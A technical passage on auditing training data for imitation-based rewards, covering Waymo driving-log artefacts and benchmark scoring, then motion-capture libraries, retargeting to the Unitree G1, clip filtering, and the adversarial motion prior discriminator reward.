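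Some of the slow starts that Zhang and colleagues attribute to older software may have come from a cautious test driver. The "human" data that Cornelisse and colleagues used may also include driving by Waymo's software. Their finding that a little logged driving reduces collisions still stands, but this uncertainty makes it weaker evidence that the driving had to be human.

Training only on the surrounding vehicles avoids most of this uncertainty, but their tracks are noisier than the recording car's, and a few of the vehicles may be other Waymo cars.

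### What smoothing removes

Waymo computed the surrounding vehicles' tracks after the drive, so its software could use later frames as well as earlier ones. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe the method:

1. A neural network draws a box around each object in each frame.
2. A tracker links the boxes over time. It uses a Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a prediction from the object's earlier motion.
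3. A classifier sorts the objects into static and moving ones. A static object gets one box for its whole track.
4. For a moving object, another network redraws the box in every frame, using laser points and boxes from the surrounding frames.

Some smoothing is unavoidable, because small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. With positions x recorded every Δt = 0.1 seconds, the acceleration is

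a_t = (x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}) / Δt²

If the position errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in a_t has standard deviation √6·σ/Δt², or about 245σ. When σ is one centimetre, this is about 2.4 metres per second squared, as large as ordinary braking.

But smoothing also removes real events. A simple smoother averages each frame with the five before it and the five after it. If a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second (five frames), smoothing lowers the peak to 6 × 5/11 ≈ 2.7 metres per second squared and stretches the braking to about 1.5 seconds. The car still loses 3 metres per second, but the emergency braking now looks like routine slowing.

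The braking also appears to start half a second early, because each average includes later frames, so drivers would seem to react to a traffic light faster than they did. Averaging hides hesitations too. If a car creeps forward, pauses for three tenths of a second and moves on, its smoothed speed never reaches zero.

Waymo's network is more sophisticated than an average, and its effect on braking is unknown. Qi and colleagues tested the positions of its boxes and found them about as accurate as those of experienced human labellers on five sequences. For moving vehicles, the share of correct boxes rose from 80.7 per cent when the network used only the current frame to 85.7 per cent with the whole track, so tuning for this measure favours using many neighbouring frames. Ettinger and colleagues also compared box positions with human labels. Neither test shows whether the processing preserves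 hard stops.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the processing suppresses start-up delays, stop-and-go movement in queues, sudden braking for hazards and sideways wobble during lane changes. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Smoothing does not explain the long headways well, because it barely changes the time at which a car crosses a line. Waymo's search for high accelerations also has the opposite effect, since it adds hard braking that a random sample would mostly have missed.

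### Missing traffic lights

Waymo's record of traffic lights has much larger gaps. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, examined more than 360,000 nine-second scenarios that include a junction with lights. In these, 71.7 per cent of the signal states were missing or unknown, mainly because the recording car's cameras see the lights facing its own approach but can miss the others. Some of the recorded states are also wrong. At least one vehicle appears to run a red light in 15.7 per cent of the scenarios, a rate the team considers unreasonably high.

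When a traffic light's state is missing, the data don't show why cars stop there. In one scene, a car on a side street may wait at a red light that wasn't recorded, while in another a car drives straight through the same junction. A reward model trained on both would treat stopping and driving on as equally normal there, and could not penalise running a red light because the data would not show that the light was red. The gaps also prevented Zhang and colleagues from measuring how long the first driver in a queue took to react to a green light, so their headways begin with the second car.

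Yan and colleagues infer the missing traffic-light states from the traffic. Cars that cross the stop line at speed suggest a green light, and cars that brake or wait suggest a red one. Strong evidence overrides the recorded state. The method then picks the closest combination of green lights that a standard American signal controller allows, removes implausibly short phases and adds two seconds of yellow.

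The repair fills every gap and reduces the share of scenarios with apparent red-light running to 2.9 per cent. On a simulated junction where the team hid or corrupted most of the signals, it correctly recovered more than 96 per cent of their states. The corrected data are public, and anyone who trains a driving reward on Waymo's scenes should probably use them.

However, the repair is partly circular because it infers the colour of the light from how people drive. If a driver speeds through a red light, the corrected data can show that light as green. The remaining 2.9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often people run red lights. A reward model can learn from the repaired data that cars normally stop at red, but a hand-written rule is a safer way to penalise violations.

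### False collisions and the realism benchmark

Because of errors in the boxes and the map, the logs contain events that never happened. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse drew 5,000 random scenarios from Waymo's training set and checked the recorded paths of the road users that Waymo selects for prediction. Of these paths, 4.2 per cent contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road.

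She attributes the collisions to labelling errors. The mileage supports this explanation, since one would expect at most a handful of real crashes in the whole dataset. It is less clear that the off-road events are errors, because cars do cross the edge of the road to enter a driveway or car park. Including every road user would add more false events, because the selected ones have cleaner tracks than the rest. The recording car's track is much cleaner, with overlaps in only about 0.1 per cent of the scenarios that Zhou and colleagues replayed.

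These errors matter for any measure of resemblance to the log. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used benchmark for simulated traffic, which defines realistic agents as those that match the distribution of recorded driving. The simulated road users continue each scene 32 times, for eight seconds each time. The benchmark then uses those 32 runs to calculate the probability of the recorded values of features such as speed, distance to other objects and collisions. Collisions and leaving the road each carry a quarter of the total weight.

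Cornelisse scored several altered copies of the log. Her figures come from two different sets of scenarios.

| Simulated driving | Scenarios | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the log | Cleaned set without collisions or off-road events | 0.820 |
| The same copy with one collision added to each of the 32 runs | Cleaned set | 0.57 |
| Random actions | Cleaned set | 0.454 |
| Copy of the log with all collisions and off-road events removed | 5,000 random training scenarios, errors included | 0.72 |

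For the last row, she kept the recorded movements and set every collision and off-road marker to zero. This "superhuman" driver scored well below an exact copy of the log, errors included. When the log contains a false collision, the benchmark checks how often the simulated car collided. Since it never did, the benchmark treats the recorded collision as nearly impossible and gives a low score.

With a score of 0.72, the error-free driver would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. This ranking is rough, because the leaderboard uses other scenarios and scores vary between sets of scenarios. For the same reason, the difference between 0.820 and 0.72 does not measure how much avoiding errors lowers the score. Montali and colleagues report 0.722 for replaying the log under the 2023 rules, but its similarity to Cornelisse's 0.72 is a coincidence.

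Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently found the same problem in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*. In one of their scenarios, noise makes the recorded car hit the edge of the road, so a policy that drives more safely gets a lower realism score. The results of Cornelisse and colleagues also show that a more realistic policy can be less safe. Their most realistic policy, an imitation model with a realism score of 0.755, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of test scenarios. The policy trained with 30 minutes of logged driving scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7 per cent.

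A learned reward can have the same flaw. Suppose a discriminator classifies whole paths, 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths contain a false collision, and the policy collides in 0.7 per cent of its simulated ones. With equal numbers of each, a path with a collision is six times as likely to be recorded as simulated. An ideal discriminator that used only collisions would give that path a probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent, of being recorded, so the policy would earn a higher style reward for crashing. More data of the same quality would not help, because the share of false collisions would stay the same.

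Cornelisse recommends treating collisions and off-road events as hard constraints, separate from the measure of human-likeness. For a reward, this means removing the false events from the training data and penalising real ones in the task reward. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh any style reward a collision might still receive.

### An audit for any driving log

Most of these problems are easy to look for before training starts:

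1. Find out from the publisher's documentation who or what drove the recording car. If the answer is unclear, keep its path separate and train the reward with and without it.
2. Count the paths with overlapping boxes or off-road positions, and compare the overlaps with the number of crashes to expect from the mileage. Look at about 50 cases by eye. It is better to correct or mask the faulty moments than to delete whole tracks, because false overlaps are probably most common in dense traffic.
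3. Compute accelerations and gaps from the positions. Zhang and colleagues discarded any episode with an acceleration above 10 metres per second squared or a gap that changed by more than 30 metres in a tenth of a second. This removed fewer than 1 per cent of their episodes, so a much higher share suggests poor tracking.
4. Compare the hardest braking in the log with measurements from a source that did not go through the same software. If the log has far less of it, smoothing is a likely cause.
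5. At junctions with lights, calculate the share of signal states that are missing and the share of scenes in which a vehicle seems to run a red light.
6. Measure headways by place in the queue and compare them with a local traffic study that timed cars at the same line.
7. If possible, film an hour of traffic where the agent will drive and compare it with the log. Any significance test should shuffle whole episodes, not pairs of them.
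8. Once the reward model exists, score a held-out part of the log twice, first unchanged and then with the false collisions and off-road events removed. If the second score is lower, the model is rewarding the errors.

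## Choosing and preparing a motion-capture library

Motion-capture clips are easier to interpret than driving logs in one respect, because the studio knows who moved and usually told them what to do. But most clips show a human body, while the agent is a robot or an animated character with different proportions. Developers have to convert the clips to the agent's body and discard those that no longer make sense, which removes some of the behaviour they chose the library for.

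### From markers to poses

Optical motion capture uses a ring of cameras and small markers on the performer's body. In each frame, software calculates the position in space of every marker that several cameras record. The markers sit on the skin or clothing and the joints lie inside the body, so a second program has to estimate the pose from these positions.

Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), in *AMASS*, did this for 15 older datasets, which used anything from 37 to 91 markers. They fitted a model of the human body, learned from 3D scans, in two stages:

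1. For each performer, the software takes 12 random frames and searches for the body shape, poses and marker placements that best explain where the markers were.
2. It then keeps the shape and placements fixed and finds the pose in every frame, with a penalty on abrupt changes.

The penalty reduces jitter, but like the smoothing of Waymo's tracks, it may also soften real jolts, such as a hard landing. The flaw in the hands is more obvious, because the software gives them an average pose when the performer wore no hand markers. A reward model trained on those hands would treat motionless fingers as normal, so it is safer to leave the fingers out.

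A clip stores little more than a sequence of poses. In AMASS, each pose consists of 159 numbers, with three for the rotation of each of 52 joints and three for the position of the whole body. Noitom Robotics' *HiPHI*, a newer library, stores 55 joints 90 times a second and also includes the performer's bone lengths.

Velocities usually have to be calculated from successive poses, and the result depends on the formula. In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot on five libraries and found that the libraries calculated velocity differently, so they recalculated all velocities with one method. A style reward also needs one method for both recorded and simulated motion, because a discriminator could otherwise tell them apart just from how velocity was calculated.

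The recordings and the simulation also have to use the same frame rate, because the style reward in *AMP* depends on two consecutive states. If the recorded states are 1/30 of a second apart and the simulated ones 1/60, an agent that walks perfectly seems to cover only half the distance it should per step.

### Six libraries compared

The table compares three older libraries, two from 2026 and one collection of walking styles. *BABEL* (Punnakkal, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) gives the hours for LAFAN1 and for CMU, the Carnegie Mellon University database. *BONES-SEED* is Bones Studio's official description of its library of that name. *HiPHI* (Ji, Ma et al., 2026) describes how Noitom's HiPHI library came about, and the library's licence terms come from eWeek's *Noitom Releases 617-Hour HiPHI Motion Dataset for Humanoid AI Research* (2026).

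| Library | Hours | Performers | Kinds of motion | Tracks objects | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU | 9 | Check with publisher | 23 kinds, including playground activity, pantomime and two-person scenes | Check with publisher | Check with publisher |
| AMASS | 42 at release | 346 | 15 merged datasets, including CMU; walking, running, dancing, gesturing | No | Open to researchers; check terms |
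| LAFAN1 | 4.6 | Check with publisher | Locomotion, some on uneven terrain; dancing; fighting | No | Check with publisher |
| 100STYLE | Check with publisher | Check with publisher | Locomotion in different styles | Check with publisher | Check with publisher |
| BONES-SEED | 288, including mirror images | 522 listed | Locomotion, gestures, object handling, dance, sport, game moves | No | Its own licence, which users must accept before download |
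| HiPHI | 617.5, including mirror images | 132 | Whole-body movement; handling of 40 objects | Yes, for 245.7 hours | Free for non-commercial research |

CMU is part of AMASS, so anyone who combines the two counts the same clips twice. AMASS has grown since its release, and the version Ji and colleagues evaluated had 62.9 hours. HiPHI's total is 308.7 hours of capture plus a left-right mirrored copy of every clip.

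A single gait may not require a large library, since the robot dog learned one from four and a half seconds of motion capture. Size matters more when an agent has to do many things. When Ji and colleagues trained a simulated robot to follow recorded motions, its error on four other libraries kept falling as they increased the training data from 3 to 300 hours of HiPHI.

They also compared the libraries' variety directly. They cut each library into one-second windows, drew at most 5,000 from each, and trained a network to compress each window into a few numbers. They then plotted the results on a 55-by-55 grid. HiPHI's windows filled 1,620 cells, about 13 per cent more than the 1,438 filled by those of BONES-SEED. HiPHI filled more cells under every setting they tried, but the mapping method distorts distances, so the percentage itself means little. A one-second window is too short to show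 whether a library contains longer behaviour, such as walking to a table, picking something up and carrying it away.

HiPHI is the best fit for work with objects. AMASS has the most useful labels for checking which actions it contains. BONES-SEED is probably the strongest choice for ordinary walking by people of many sizes, but its headline figures need checking first.

### An audit of BONES-SEED

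BONES-SEED contains 142,220 motions, of which 71,132 are originals and 71,088 are mirror images. About 144 of its 288 hours are therefore separate performances.

Mirroring clips is useful for a robot with identical left and right sides, since it stops the reward from favouring one performer's stronger leg. But it also removes real differences between left and right. Most people reach for a door handle with their right hand, but after mirroring, the data contain as many left-handed reaches as right-handed ones. Each clip and its mirror image should go into the same set, training or test, for the same reason that overlapping windows of traffic should.

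Bones Studio divides the motions into eight packages:

| Package | Motions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 74,488 | 52.4% |
| Communication | 21,493 | 15.1% |
| Interactions with objects | 14,643 | 10.3% |
| Dances | 11,006 | 7.7% |
| Gaming | 8,700 | 6.1% |
| Everyday | 5,816 | 4.1% |
| Sport | 3,993 | 2.8% |
| Other | 2,081 | 1.5% |

More than half of the library is locomotion, but a finer set of categories lists only 20 martial-arts motions, or 0.014 per cent of the total. If half of those are mirror images, there are ten performances, which would last a little over a minute in total at the library's average length of 7.3 seconds. A random batch of 21,120 transitions, the size Escontrela and colleagues used, would contain about three from martial arts.

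The category label may not cover every fighting move. The Gaming package contains "game-inspired actions", and *Kimodo* (2026), a paper on generating human motion, lists video-game combat among the contents of a larger library from the same studio. Searching the text descriptions as well as the categories could therefore turn up more punches.

A category's share of the clips can also differ from its share of the time, and a discriminator that samples transitions at random draws from each category in proportion to its total length. In the five libraries that Cao and colleagues combined, object interaction made up 21 per cent of the clips but 31 per cent of the hours. BONES-SEED lists the length of every motion, so an audit can count hours instead of clips. The number of clips is also a poor measure of variety. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid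 Robots*, argue that extra clips help mainly by widening the range of behaviour, so adding similar clips helps little.

The number of performers is uncertain. Bones Studio lists 522, but *MotionBricks* (2026), a paper on generating animation, counts 163 for BONES-SEED, and *Kimodo* gives 170 for the larger 700-hour library. Some people may have received a new identifier when they returned for another session, or the studio may have recorded more people after those counts. The metadata include foot length, shoulder span and other measurements, so a user could look for identifiers that seem to belong to the same person.

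### Performed styles

BONES-SEED labels many motions with a style, such as "hurry", "old", "injured leg" or "injured torso". Performers act out these styles, and the metadata classify them as actors, dancers, stunt performers and so on. A healthy actor who imitates a limp still has two strong legs and good balance, and can drop the limp at any moment to avoid a fall, which someone with an injury may not be able to do.

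The styles therefore add variety of movement but not of people. A recognisable imitation of an old man may suit a game character, but it is weak evidence for a reward that should reflect how older people walk, because actors may exaggerate the features that an audience expects. The metadata allow a partial check, since they give each performer's age and the oldest is 71. If the neutral walks of the oldest performers differ a lot from the "old" walks of the younger ones, the style label describes acting more than age.

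The performers in BONES-SEED range from 145 to 199 cm in height and from 38 to 145 kg in weight. Tripathi, Taheri and colleagues (2024) point out in *HUMOS* that body shape affects how people move, and that many models ignore this by putting every motion on an average body. BONES-SEED offers one version that puts all motions on a single skeleton and another that keeps each performer's proportions. The single-skeleton version preserves how a heavy person walks but omits the weight that explains it.

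Tripathi and colleagues note that AMASS seldom has different people performing the same motion, so it is hard to tell whether a feature belongs to the motion or to the person. HiPHI is better here, with an average of about 24 performers per motion label.

### The long tail in AMASS

The best available inventory of AMASS is BABEL, a set of action labels made by Punnakkal and colleagues. They showed animations of AMASS clips to crowd workers, who named every action and marked when it began and ended. The labels cover 43.5 hours of motion and sort the actions into 260 categories.

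The number of examples per category falls steeply. The most common category, "transition", is the movement between one action and the next and has 18,447 examples. The 50th, catching, has 417, the 100th has 86, and the 200th, a gesture of disagreement, has eight. The remaining 60 categories have at most eight examples each.

Labels for whole clips omit much of the movement in them. Punnakkal and colleagues found that in a typical clip of someone picking up an object and putting it down, the action took up only 20 per cent of the time, while walking to and from the object took up 40 per cent. A user who selects clips by label to balance a dataset will therefore get more walking than the labels suggest.

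Many clips also begin with a T-pose, in which the performer stands with both arms stretched out sideways so that the software can calibrate. The change from T-pose to walking is among the frequent transitions in BABEL's labels. Unless someone trims the T-poses, a style reward will count them as normal behaviour, and an agent can easily hold the pose.

Punnakkal and colleagues also measured how rare actions affect a trained network. Their network, trained to recognise 120 categories of action, was right on its first guess for 38.4 per cent of the test examples. Its accuracy fell to 17.6 per cent when every category counted equally in the average, so it did much worse on rare actions. A training method that gives rare categories more weight raised this average to 26.2 per cent but lowered accuracy across all test examples to 27.9 per cent. A discriminator does a different job but is trained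 on data with the same imbalance.

HiPHI has a flatter distribution by design. Ji and colleagues started with a database of word meanings, chose 214 labels such as "walk", "kneel" and "push", and asked performers to vary the speed, direction and posture of each. The 50 most common labels still make up 53.7 per cent of the hours. Ji and colleagues also left out activities that robots don't need, such as sleeping and eating. This is sensible for robots, but it means that the share of each activity in HiPHI doesn't show how often people do it in daily life.

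### What the clips leave out

**Forces and effort.** HiPHI records positions and doesn't measure contact forces, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Physics recovers part of the missing information. If m is the performer's mass, a the acceleration of the body's centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, the total force from the surroundings is

F = m·(a − g)

where a and g are vectors. But many different divisions of this force between two feet, or between the feet and a hand on a table, can produce the same movement. Muscle effort is harder still to recover, because opposing muscles can tense without moving the joint. A style reward that sees only poses will score a relaxed stance and a rigid one about equally, although the rigid one would cost a robot far more energy.

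**Objects and ground.** Ji and colleagues describe clips of "a person sitting in the air", in which the studio recorded the sitter but not the chair. *MotionBricks* reports that the Bones Studio data also lack finger motion, object motion and continuous terrain. The data contain only one or two clips of vaulting over a one-metre obstacle.

**Real falls.** A performer who falls for a recording knows that the fall is coming and can choose how to land. Even clips of someone getting up are rare. Cao and colleagues counted 149 among about 175,000, or 1.2 hours out of 851. These figures include mirrored copies.

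**Children and people with impaired movement.** The youngest performer in BONES-SEED is 17. Noitom lists its performers' height, weight and gender but not their age, and neither library's metadata has a field for disability. A reward model trained on these libraries could score a safe, slow walk with crutches as unnatural.

A pose reveals little about its purpose. Raising a hand to wipe sweat from the forehead looks nearly the same as raising it to block the sun, an example Ji and colleagues use to argue against counting scripts as separate motions. BONES-SEED has up to six written descriptions per motion, but the examples it gives describe what the person does, such as reading a newspaper while sitting, rather than why. There is also usually no record of what the performer could see. *RoboMoCap* (2026), which pairs motion capture with a camera worn by the performer, notes that such pairing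 is generally missing from motion datasets.

### Converting the clips to another body

Retargeting means adapting recorded human motion to the proportions and joints of another body. Much of the recent work uses the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints: six in each leg, seven in each arm and three in the waist. It has no neck joints, so retargeting must either drop a nod or turn it into a bow from the waist.

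The standard method is inverse kinematics, which looks for joint angles that put the robot's body parts where the human's were. In its simplest form, it solves

minimise over q: Σ wᵢ·‖pᵢ(q) − s·hᵢ‖²

for each frame. Here q is the set of joint angles, pᵢ(q) the resulting position of the robot's body part i, hᵢ the position of the same part on the human, s a factor that scales the human to the robot's size, and wᵢ the importance of that part.

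A single scale factor can't correct for different proportions. If the robot's legs are shorter relative to its arms than the performer's, matching the hand positions may pull the feet off the ground. Tripathi and colleagues warn that simply copying a motion to another body makes the feet slide, float or sink into the floor.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, compared four methods on the G1. The first two scale the human skeleton, and GMR is a more carefully engineered version of inverse kinematics. SINK first reshapes a model of the human body to match the robot. PhySINK, their own method, adds penalties for exceeding the joint limits and for two faults at the feet:

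L_ground = Σ c·z²

L_skate = Σ c·‖v‖

where z is the height of part of the foot relative to the floor, v its horizontal velocity, and c a number from 0 to 1 for how fully that part touched the ground in the original clip. The sums run over the parts of both feet and over all frames.

The middle columns of the table give the percentage of frames that passed each test. The last column gives the percentage of motions that a simulated robot could follow after training on AMASS clips converted by each method.

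| Method | Pose close to the human's | Not floating | Not below the floor | Not sliding | Motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse kinematics | 27.6 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 | 52.8 |
| GMR | 56.3 | 14.7 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 61.7 |
| SINK | 94.8 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 76.2 |
| PhySINK | 94.8 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 89.7 | 79.5 |

All four methods used the same human clips for the results in the last column, so the conversion method clearly matters. Most of the gain came from reshaping the body. SINK left the feet more than a centimetre below the floor in most contact frames, yet correcting this and the other physical faults added only 3.3 percentage points. A faithful pose is probably the first thing to get right for a style reward, too.

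The older methods also score better when they are well tuned. Cao and colleagues used a modified GMR that forbids contact with the floor and between body parts, and 84 per cent of their clips passed a strict set of physical checks.

### Removing clips that float or slide

Some faults are in the original recordings of human motion, before any conversion. Ji and colleagues measured three of them. The second column of the table gives the depth below the floor that only 5 per cent of measurements exceeded.

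| Library | Depth below floor | Time spent floating | Speed of feet near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMASS | 111 mm | 0.76% | 87 mm/s |
| BONES-SEED | 18 mm | 1.02% | 86 mm/s |
| LAFAN1 | 29 mm | 7.22% | 157 mm/s |
| HiPHI | 8 mm | 0.015% | 64 mm/s |

The comparison comes from HiPHI's makers, and its figures can include more than recording errors. LAFAN1 includes movement over uneven terrain, so some of its "floating" probably comes from performers standing on something the file omits. The last column covers any foot within 3 cm of the ground, including one that is landing or lifting off, so even a perfect recording would not score zero.

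These faults matter for a style reward because the simulated agent must obey physics that the clips violate. If the recorded feet hover two centimetres above the floor and the discriminator's inputs include foot height, an agent that stands properly will not match the data. It may learn to walk on its toes to match more closely.

Cao and colleagues describe the most detailed set of checks. They reject a converted clip if any of the following occurs:

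- a body part other than a foot sinks more than 5 mm into the floor, or a foot does
- two body parts overlap by more than 30 mm in any frame
- a part that touched the ground in the original floats more than 50 mm above it for over 5 per cent of the contact frames, or for more than five frames in a row
- a joint turns faster than 25 radians per second
- automatic repairs changed more than 10 per cent of the frames.

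Before these checks, their software smooths the joint angles, repairs isolated jumps and lifts the body out of the floor. Of 31,528 clips that had passed the checks without smoothing, 3,006 failed after it, about half of them because body parts now overlapped. The checks should therefore run last, on the data that the reward model will use.

The team kept 30,652 of 35,252 HiPHI clips, or 87 per cent. With the first version of the software, only 27 per cent had passed the checks. An AI coding agent then revised the software repeatedly, keeping a change only if more clips passed. The team did not allow the agent to alter the checks.

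The team measured how far the robot's pose was from the human's but did not reject clips where the difference was large. A clip can therefore pass the checks because the software changed the movement until it became physically possible. This may be acceptable for a robot that only has to follow commands, but a style reward is supposed to capture how people move, so the clips used to train it should also meet a limit on pose error.

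### Removing clips that depend on missing objects

A clip of someone sitting on a chair can pass every check on joint speed and still be impossible to imitate without the chair. The simplest way to remove such clips is to search their names. Cao and colleagues filtered BONES-SEED this way, dropping motions with chairs, beds, boxes, stairs and ladders, as well as some acrobatics such as handstands. Names are unreliable, though. A filter that looked only for "chair" would keep BONES-SEED's clip "read_newspaper_sitting", and about half of the AMASS clips have names that don't describe the motion. A filter can instead use BONES-SEED's separate field for props or, for AMASS, BABEL's labels.

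A physical test can find missing supports, such as chairs, that the names don't reveal. Lee and colleagues compare the body's centre of mass with the area that the feet cover on the floor. A centre far outside that area suggests that something else is holding the person up, but it also occurs when a person stumbles, dives or begins to fall. A filter for missing chairs may therefore remove some of the few examples of lost balance.

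*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trained its robot controller on AMASS after removing motions that involved objects or had a high retargeting error. The filters removed 29 per cent of the motions, leaving 8,123 of 11,451.

The filters select motions by content, so they can remove every example of an action that always involves an object, however common it was, while empty-handed walking mostly survives. The filter for high retargeting error probably also removes the most extreme poses, which a robot's joints can't reach. Losing the same share of motions at random would hardly matter, because even an action with only eight examples, each in a different clip, would disappear completely only about once in 20,000 times (0.29⁸).

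The same filter also changes the mix of the remaining motions. BONES-SEED has 22,437 motions in its two object categories. Removing them all would raise the share of locomotion from 52 to 62 per cent, assuming none of them count as locomotion.

Not every clip that involves an object has to be removed. The choice depends mainly on whether the object supports the person's weight. An agent can imitate someone lifting a cup without having a cup, because the cup barely affects the rest of the body, but it can't imitate someone leaning on a table or climbing a ladder without the table or ladder. A clip with a heavy box is a borderline case because the agent can copy the posture, but leaning back to balance a box makes little sense with empty arms. HiPHI includes the shapes and paths of its objects, which weigh from 0.45 to 6.25 kg, so a simulator can put them back.

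Recounting the hours for each action after every filter is useful because the total number of remaining clips doesn't show which behaviours the filter removed.

### What PHUMA gained from stricter filtering

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that filtering can be worth the data it removes. They started with Humanoid-X, which contains 231 hours of motion that software had estimated, mostly from internet videos. Such estimates are much noisier than optical motion capture, with figures that jitter, hover or sink into the ground. The team cut the motions into four-second clips, so that one bad moment wouldn't rule out a whole recording, and applied four filters, including tests for sudden jerks, missing foot contact and lack of support.

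They then trained a simulated G1 to follow the motions, and counted an attempt as successful only if the error stayed within 15 cm. Without filters, the robot followed 50.6 per cent of the test motions. With all four filters, it followed 87.0 per cent, although only 62 hours of training data remained. Any single filter gave most of that improvement, raising the figure above 80 per cent.

The test motions came from PHUMA itself and had passed the same filters, which inflates the result. The gain held on 504 new videos that the team recorded, where success rose from 39.1 to 79.6 per cent. But adding filters did not help with every kind of movement. For vertical movements in the new videos, the robot succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time with the jerk filter alone and 59.6 per cent with all four. The difference may be chance, but one would expect strict tests of ground contact to remove useful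 clips of vertical movements in particular.

The finished PHUMA dataset has 73 hours, including some motion capture and the team's own recordings. On the new videos, a robot trained on PHUMA succeeded 82.9 per cent of the time, against 70.2 per cent for one trained on AMASS. (A second table in the paper gives 78.2 for AMASS but the same results for each kind of movement, which looks like a misprint.) On a real G1, the average position error over 24 motions was 34 mm with PHUMA and 41 mm with AMASS. PHUMA had three and a half times as many hours as the version of AMASS in this comparison, so the better results can't be attributed to quality alone.

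All these tests concern motion tracking, in which the robot has to reproduce one clip at a time, so an impossible clip leads directly to failure. A style reward never requires the agent to reproduce a given clip, so a few bad clips should do less harm, and removing them may help less. Removing them is also likely to help less with optical libraries, which start out much cleaner than those built from video.

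PHUMA covers only motion on flat ground. Lee and colleagues estimate a single floor height for each motion and shift the motion to put that floor at zero. A person climbing stairs therefore appears to float higher with each step, and the foot-contact filter is likely to reject the clip. The dataset also leaves out sitting, climbing and handling objects. A style reward trained on PHUMA would have few if any examples of someone stepping up onto a stair, and could give a robot a lower score for doing so. Training a robot to climb stairs would require clips that include the stairs, or a lower weight on style during the climb.

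## Training a discriminator on motion clips as the reward

Once the clips fit the agent's body, they can supply the style reward. A common way to do this is adversarial motion priors (AMP), which Peng and colleagues published in 2021. A discriminator scores each brief moment of the agent's movement by how well it matches the whole set of clips, so the agent doesn't have to follow any particular clip.

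### The training loop

Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy moves the simulated character for a while, starting from a pose picked at random from the clips. Each pair of successive states goes into a store of recent movement, called the replay buffer.
2. The discriminator scores each pair. A formula turns the score into the style reward, which is added to the task reward.
3. The program draws equal numbers of pairs from the clips and the buffer.
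4. The discriminator learns to score the recorded pairs closer to 1 and the agent's pairs closer to −1.
5. The policy learns to make movements with a higher total reward more likely.

Random starting poses help the character learn difficult movements. If it always started upright, it would have to master the take-off of a flip before it could practise the landing.

Each round in these experiments had 4,096 steps, and a full training run had 100 to 300 million steps. At 30 steps per second, a full run covers 39 to 116 days of simulated movement, which took 30 to 140 hours to compute on 16 processor cores.

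### Why the discriminator compares pairs of states

Ho and Ermon's discriminator receives a state and the action taken in it. Motion clips contain no actions, so AMP's discriminator receives a state and the next state. In a simulator, the next state results from the action, so the pair still reflects much of what the agent did. Pairs of states also make different bodies easier to compare, since an actor's muscle signals would be of little use for judging a robot with 29 motors. The robot may be unable to reproduce some recorded pairs exactly, but Peng and colleagues found that the comparison still works for many kinds of movement.

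Because each pair covers only a thirtieth of a second, the agent can join pieces from different clips. Peng and colleagues trained a character to hit a target using 15 clips that showed walking or punching, but never both. The character learned to walk up to the target and punch it. However, a pair contains almost no information about what should happen a second later.

### From score to reward

Let D(s, s′) be the discriminator's score for the states s and s′. Training solves

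minimise over D: E_clips[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_agent[(D(s, s′) + 1)²]

where E_clips and E_agent are averages over recorded pairs and the agent's pairs. The style reward is

r_S = max[0, 1 − 0.25·(D(s, s′) − 1)²]

so a score of 1 earns a reward of 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 earns nothing.

This reward measures how common a movement is in the clips relative to the agent's own motion. Suppose we mix equal numbers of recorded and agent pairs, and a fraction f of the pairs showing a certain movement come from the clips. The score with the smallest squared error is the weighted average of the two targets, D = f·1 + (1 − f)·(−1) = 2f − 1. Putting this into the reward formula gives r_S = 1 − (1 − f)².

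| Share of such pairs that come from the clips | Ideal score D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 25% | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0% | −1 | 0 |

The reward for a movement depends on how common it is in the clips compared with the agent's current behaviour. A good walking step gets a reward of nearly 1 while the agent rarely produces one, but only 0.75 once the agent walks exactly as often and as well as the performers. The style reward can therefore fall while the agent's movement improves, which makes the reward curve a poor measure of progress.

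Peng and colleagues chose squared errors because cross-entropy, the usual loss for discriminators, tends to flatten out when the discriminator is very confident, leaving the policy with little to learn from. The choice doesn't seem to be essential, since *ASE* (2022), a follow-up that trains one policy in many skills, uses cross-entropy again, as do several later methods.

### Inputs, gradient penalty and replay buffer

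The discriminator receives the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis. Without the velocities, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground could learn to hold a fixed pose there instead. In principle, speed can be worked out from two successive poses. But a body that turns over once during a two-second clip rotates only about 6 degrees between poses, so a motionless body looks much like a rolling one. Including the speed makes the difference much clearer, because it is about 180 degrees per second for the roll and zero for the held pose.

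These inputs don't include height above the floor, so clips in which the figure floats two centimetres too high should harm this discriminator less than one that receives foot height.

**Gradient penalty.** The discriminator's loss has a third term,

(w/2)·E_clips[‖∇D‖²]

where ∇D measures how sharply the score changes when the inputs change slightly, and w is 10. If the score still slopes steeply at the recorded movements, the policy can follow the slope past them and overshoot. The penalty flattens the slope there. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, this was the most important of the components they removed. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished movements had visible flaws.

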